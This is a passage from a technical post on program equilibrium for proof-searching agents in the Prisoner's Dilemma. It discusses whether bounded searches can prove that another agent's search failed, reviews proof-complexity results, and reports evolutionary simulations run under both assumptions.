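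The case of unequal budgets is easier. If the polynomial upper bound carries over to their system, as seems likely, a DUPOC whose budget is a large enough polynomial in CupodTrollBot's budget can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both agents cooperate.

### PrudentBot and a stronger system

The same problem appears without budgets. DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed PrudentBot in 2014 to take the 3. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

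- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against a program that always defects.

Suppose that PrudentBot faces a DUPOC with no limit on its search. This DUPOC defects against the constant defector because Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic does prove that the defector defects, so it could also prove that the defector cooperates only if it were inconsistent. To establish the second condition, that this DUPOC defects against the constant defector, PrudentBot therefore has to know that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that, so PrudentBot checks the condition in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

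Critch and colleagues left a version with budgets as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues built one in which both searches use the same proof system and the same budget, and worked out how it plays against 14 programs. If proofs that a search failed don't fit within the budget, it defects against all 14. If they do fit, it cooperates with four of them, including DUPOC and a copy of itself.

A designer could give PrudentBot's second search the extra axiom. Pudlák points out that a system that proves another one consistent needs only about log n symbols to prove Con(n) for it, because it can substitute n into the general statement. With the axiom, the second check would easily fit a large budget. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, which is true in their model because every program searches the same system.

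The extra axiom only helps against programs that search the weaker system. If CupodTrollBot also searches the stronger system, a DUPOC with the axiom has the same problem as before.

An agent is probably much worse off if it reasons in the weaker system about a program that searches the stronger one. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that the weaker system can check every candidate proof to show that the stronger one has no contradiction of up to n symbols, but the resulting proof is exponentially long in n. Pudlák conjectured that no proofs of polynomial length exist. Proving this conjecture would imply NP ≠ co-NP and therefore P ≠ NP.

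A stronger system isn't always harder to reason about, so the conjecture has to be stated carefully. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Freund and Pakhomov strengthen Peano Arithmetic by adding a weakened consistency statement that Peano Arithmetic can't prove. Peano Arithmetic still has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the stronger system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols.

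*Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) starts from the conjecture that no method of proving tautologies is optimal, meaning at most polynomially worse than every other method. If the conjecture is true, there are pairs of proof systems where the first can't efficiently rule out short proofs in the second of any sentence the second can't prove, whether or not that sentence is a contradiction.

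### What the open question does to a prediction

Duclaux and colleagues also studied populations of eight programs. Four are the constant cooperator, the constant defector, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against simple test programs and react to the result. DBot, for example, runs its opponent against the constant defector and does the opposite of what the opponent did.

DUPOC defects against the constant defector, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DUPOC must prove that its own search against the constant defector would find no proof of cooperation. The outcome therefore depends on the bounded consistency problem. So does the outcome of DUPOC's game with EBot, which also defects against any program that cooperates with the constant defector. The other 34 of the 36 pairings, which include each program against its own copy, have proven outcomes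 for large budgets.

The simulation started from 1,000 random mixes of the eight programs and let programs with above-average payoffs spread, using the replicator equation. Duclaux and colleagues ran it under both assumptions:

| | Proofs of failure don't fit | Proofs of failure fit |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against DBot or EBot | 3 and −1 | 2 and 2 |
| Chance of mutual cooperation in the different equilibria | 1, 11/18 or 0 | 1, 11/18, 14/27, 43/147 or 0 |
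| Populations that reached full cooperation | 1,000 (100%) | 959 (95.9%) |

The remaining 41 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. DUPOC can invade such a population, but only very slowly.

Oddly, full cooperation is less common under the assumption that lets DUPOC cooperate with more programs, probably because DUPOC loses its advantage over DBot and EBot. It gets 2 from them instead of 3, while they get 2 instead of −1, so DUPOC may become rare before the programs it exploits have disappeared.

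Duclaux and colleagues conclude that their results for this game don't depend on the assumption. That is fair for the main finding, since nearly all populations end up cooperating either way. The choice of programs matters about as much as the assumption does. When the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that targets DUPOC, the share fell to 97.5% even under the first assumption.

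### Run the model both ways

A modeller whose agents search for proofs about each other should find the pairings whose outcome depends on proving that another agent's search failed, state whether the model assumes such a proof fits within the agent's limit, and run the model under both assumptions. In Duclaux and colleagues' larger set of 12 programs, 9 of the 78 pairings depend on this assumption.

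Two runs may not cover every possibility, because one proof of failure might fit within the budget when another doesn't, and the answer could also change with k. Suppose CUPOD plays against the program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". If that program finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, it defects. CUPOD then defects too if it can prove this within its budget, and cooperates otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues can't rule out any of these three outcomes.

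The assumption matters more in their experiments with partial transparency, where each program receives only probabilities for which of the eight programs it faces. If proofs of failure don't fit, each level of caution has a single transparency threshold, and a fully cooperative equilibrium always exists at or above it but never below. If the proofs fit, more cautious programs can also sustain full cooperation in some ranges of low transparency, lose it as transparency rises, and regain it as transparency rises further. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim a single threshold only under the assumption that proofs of failure don't fit.
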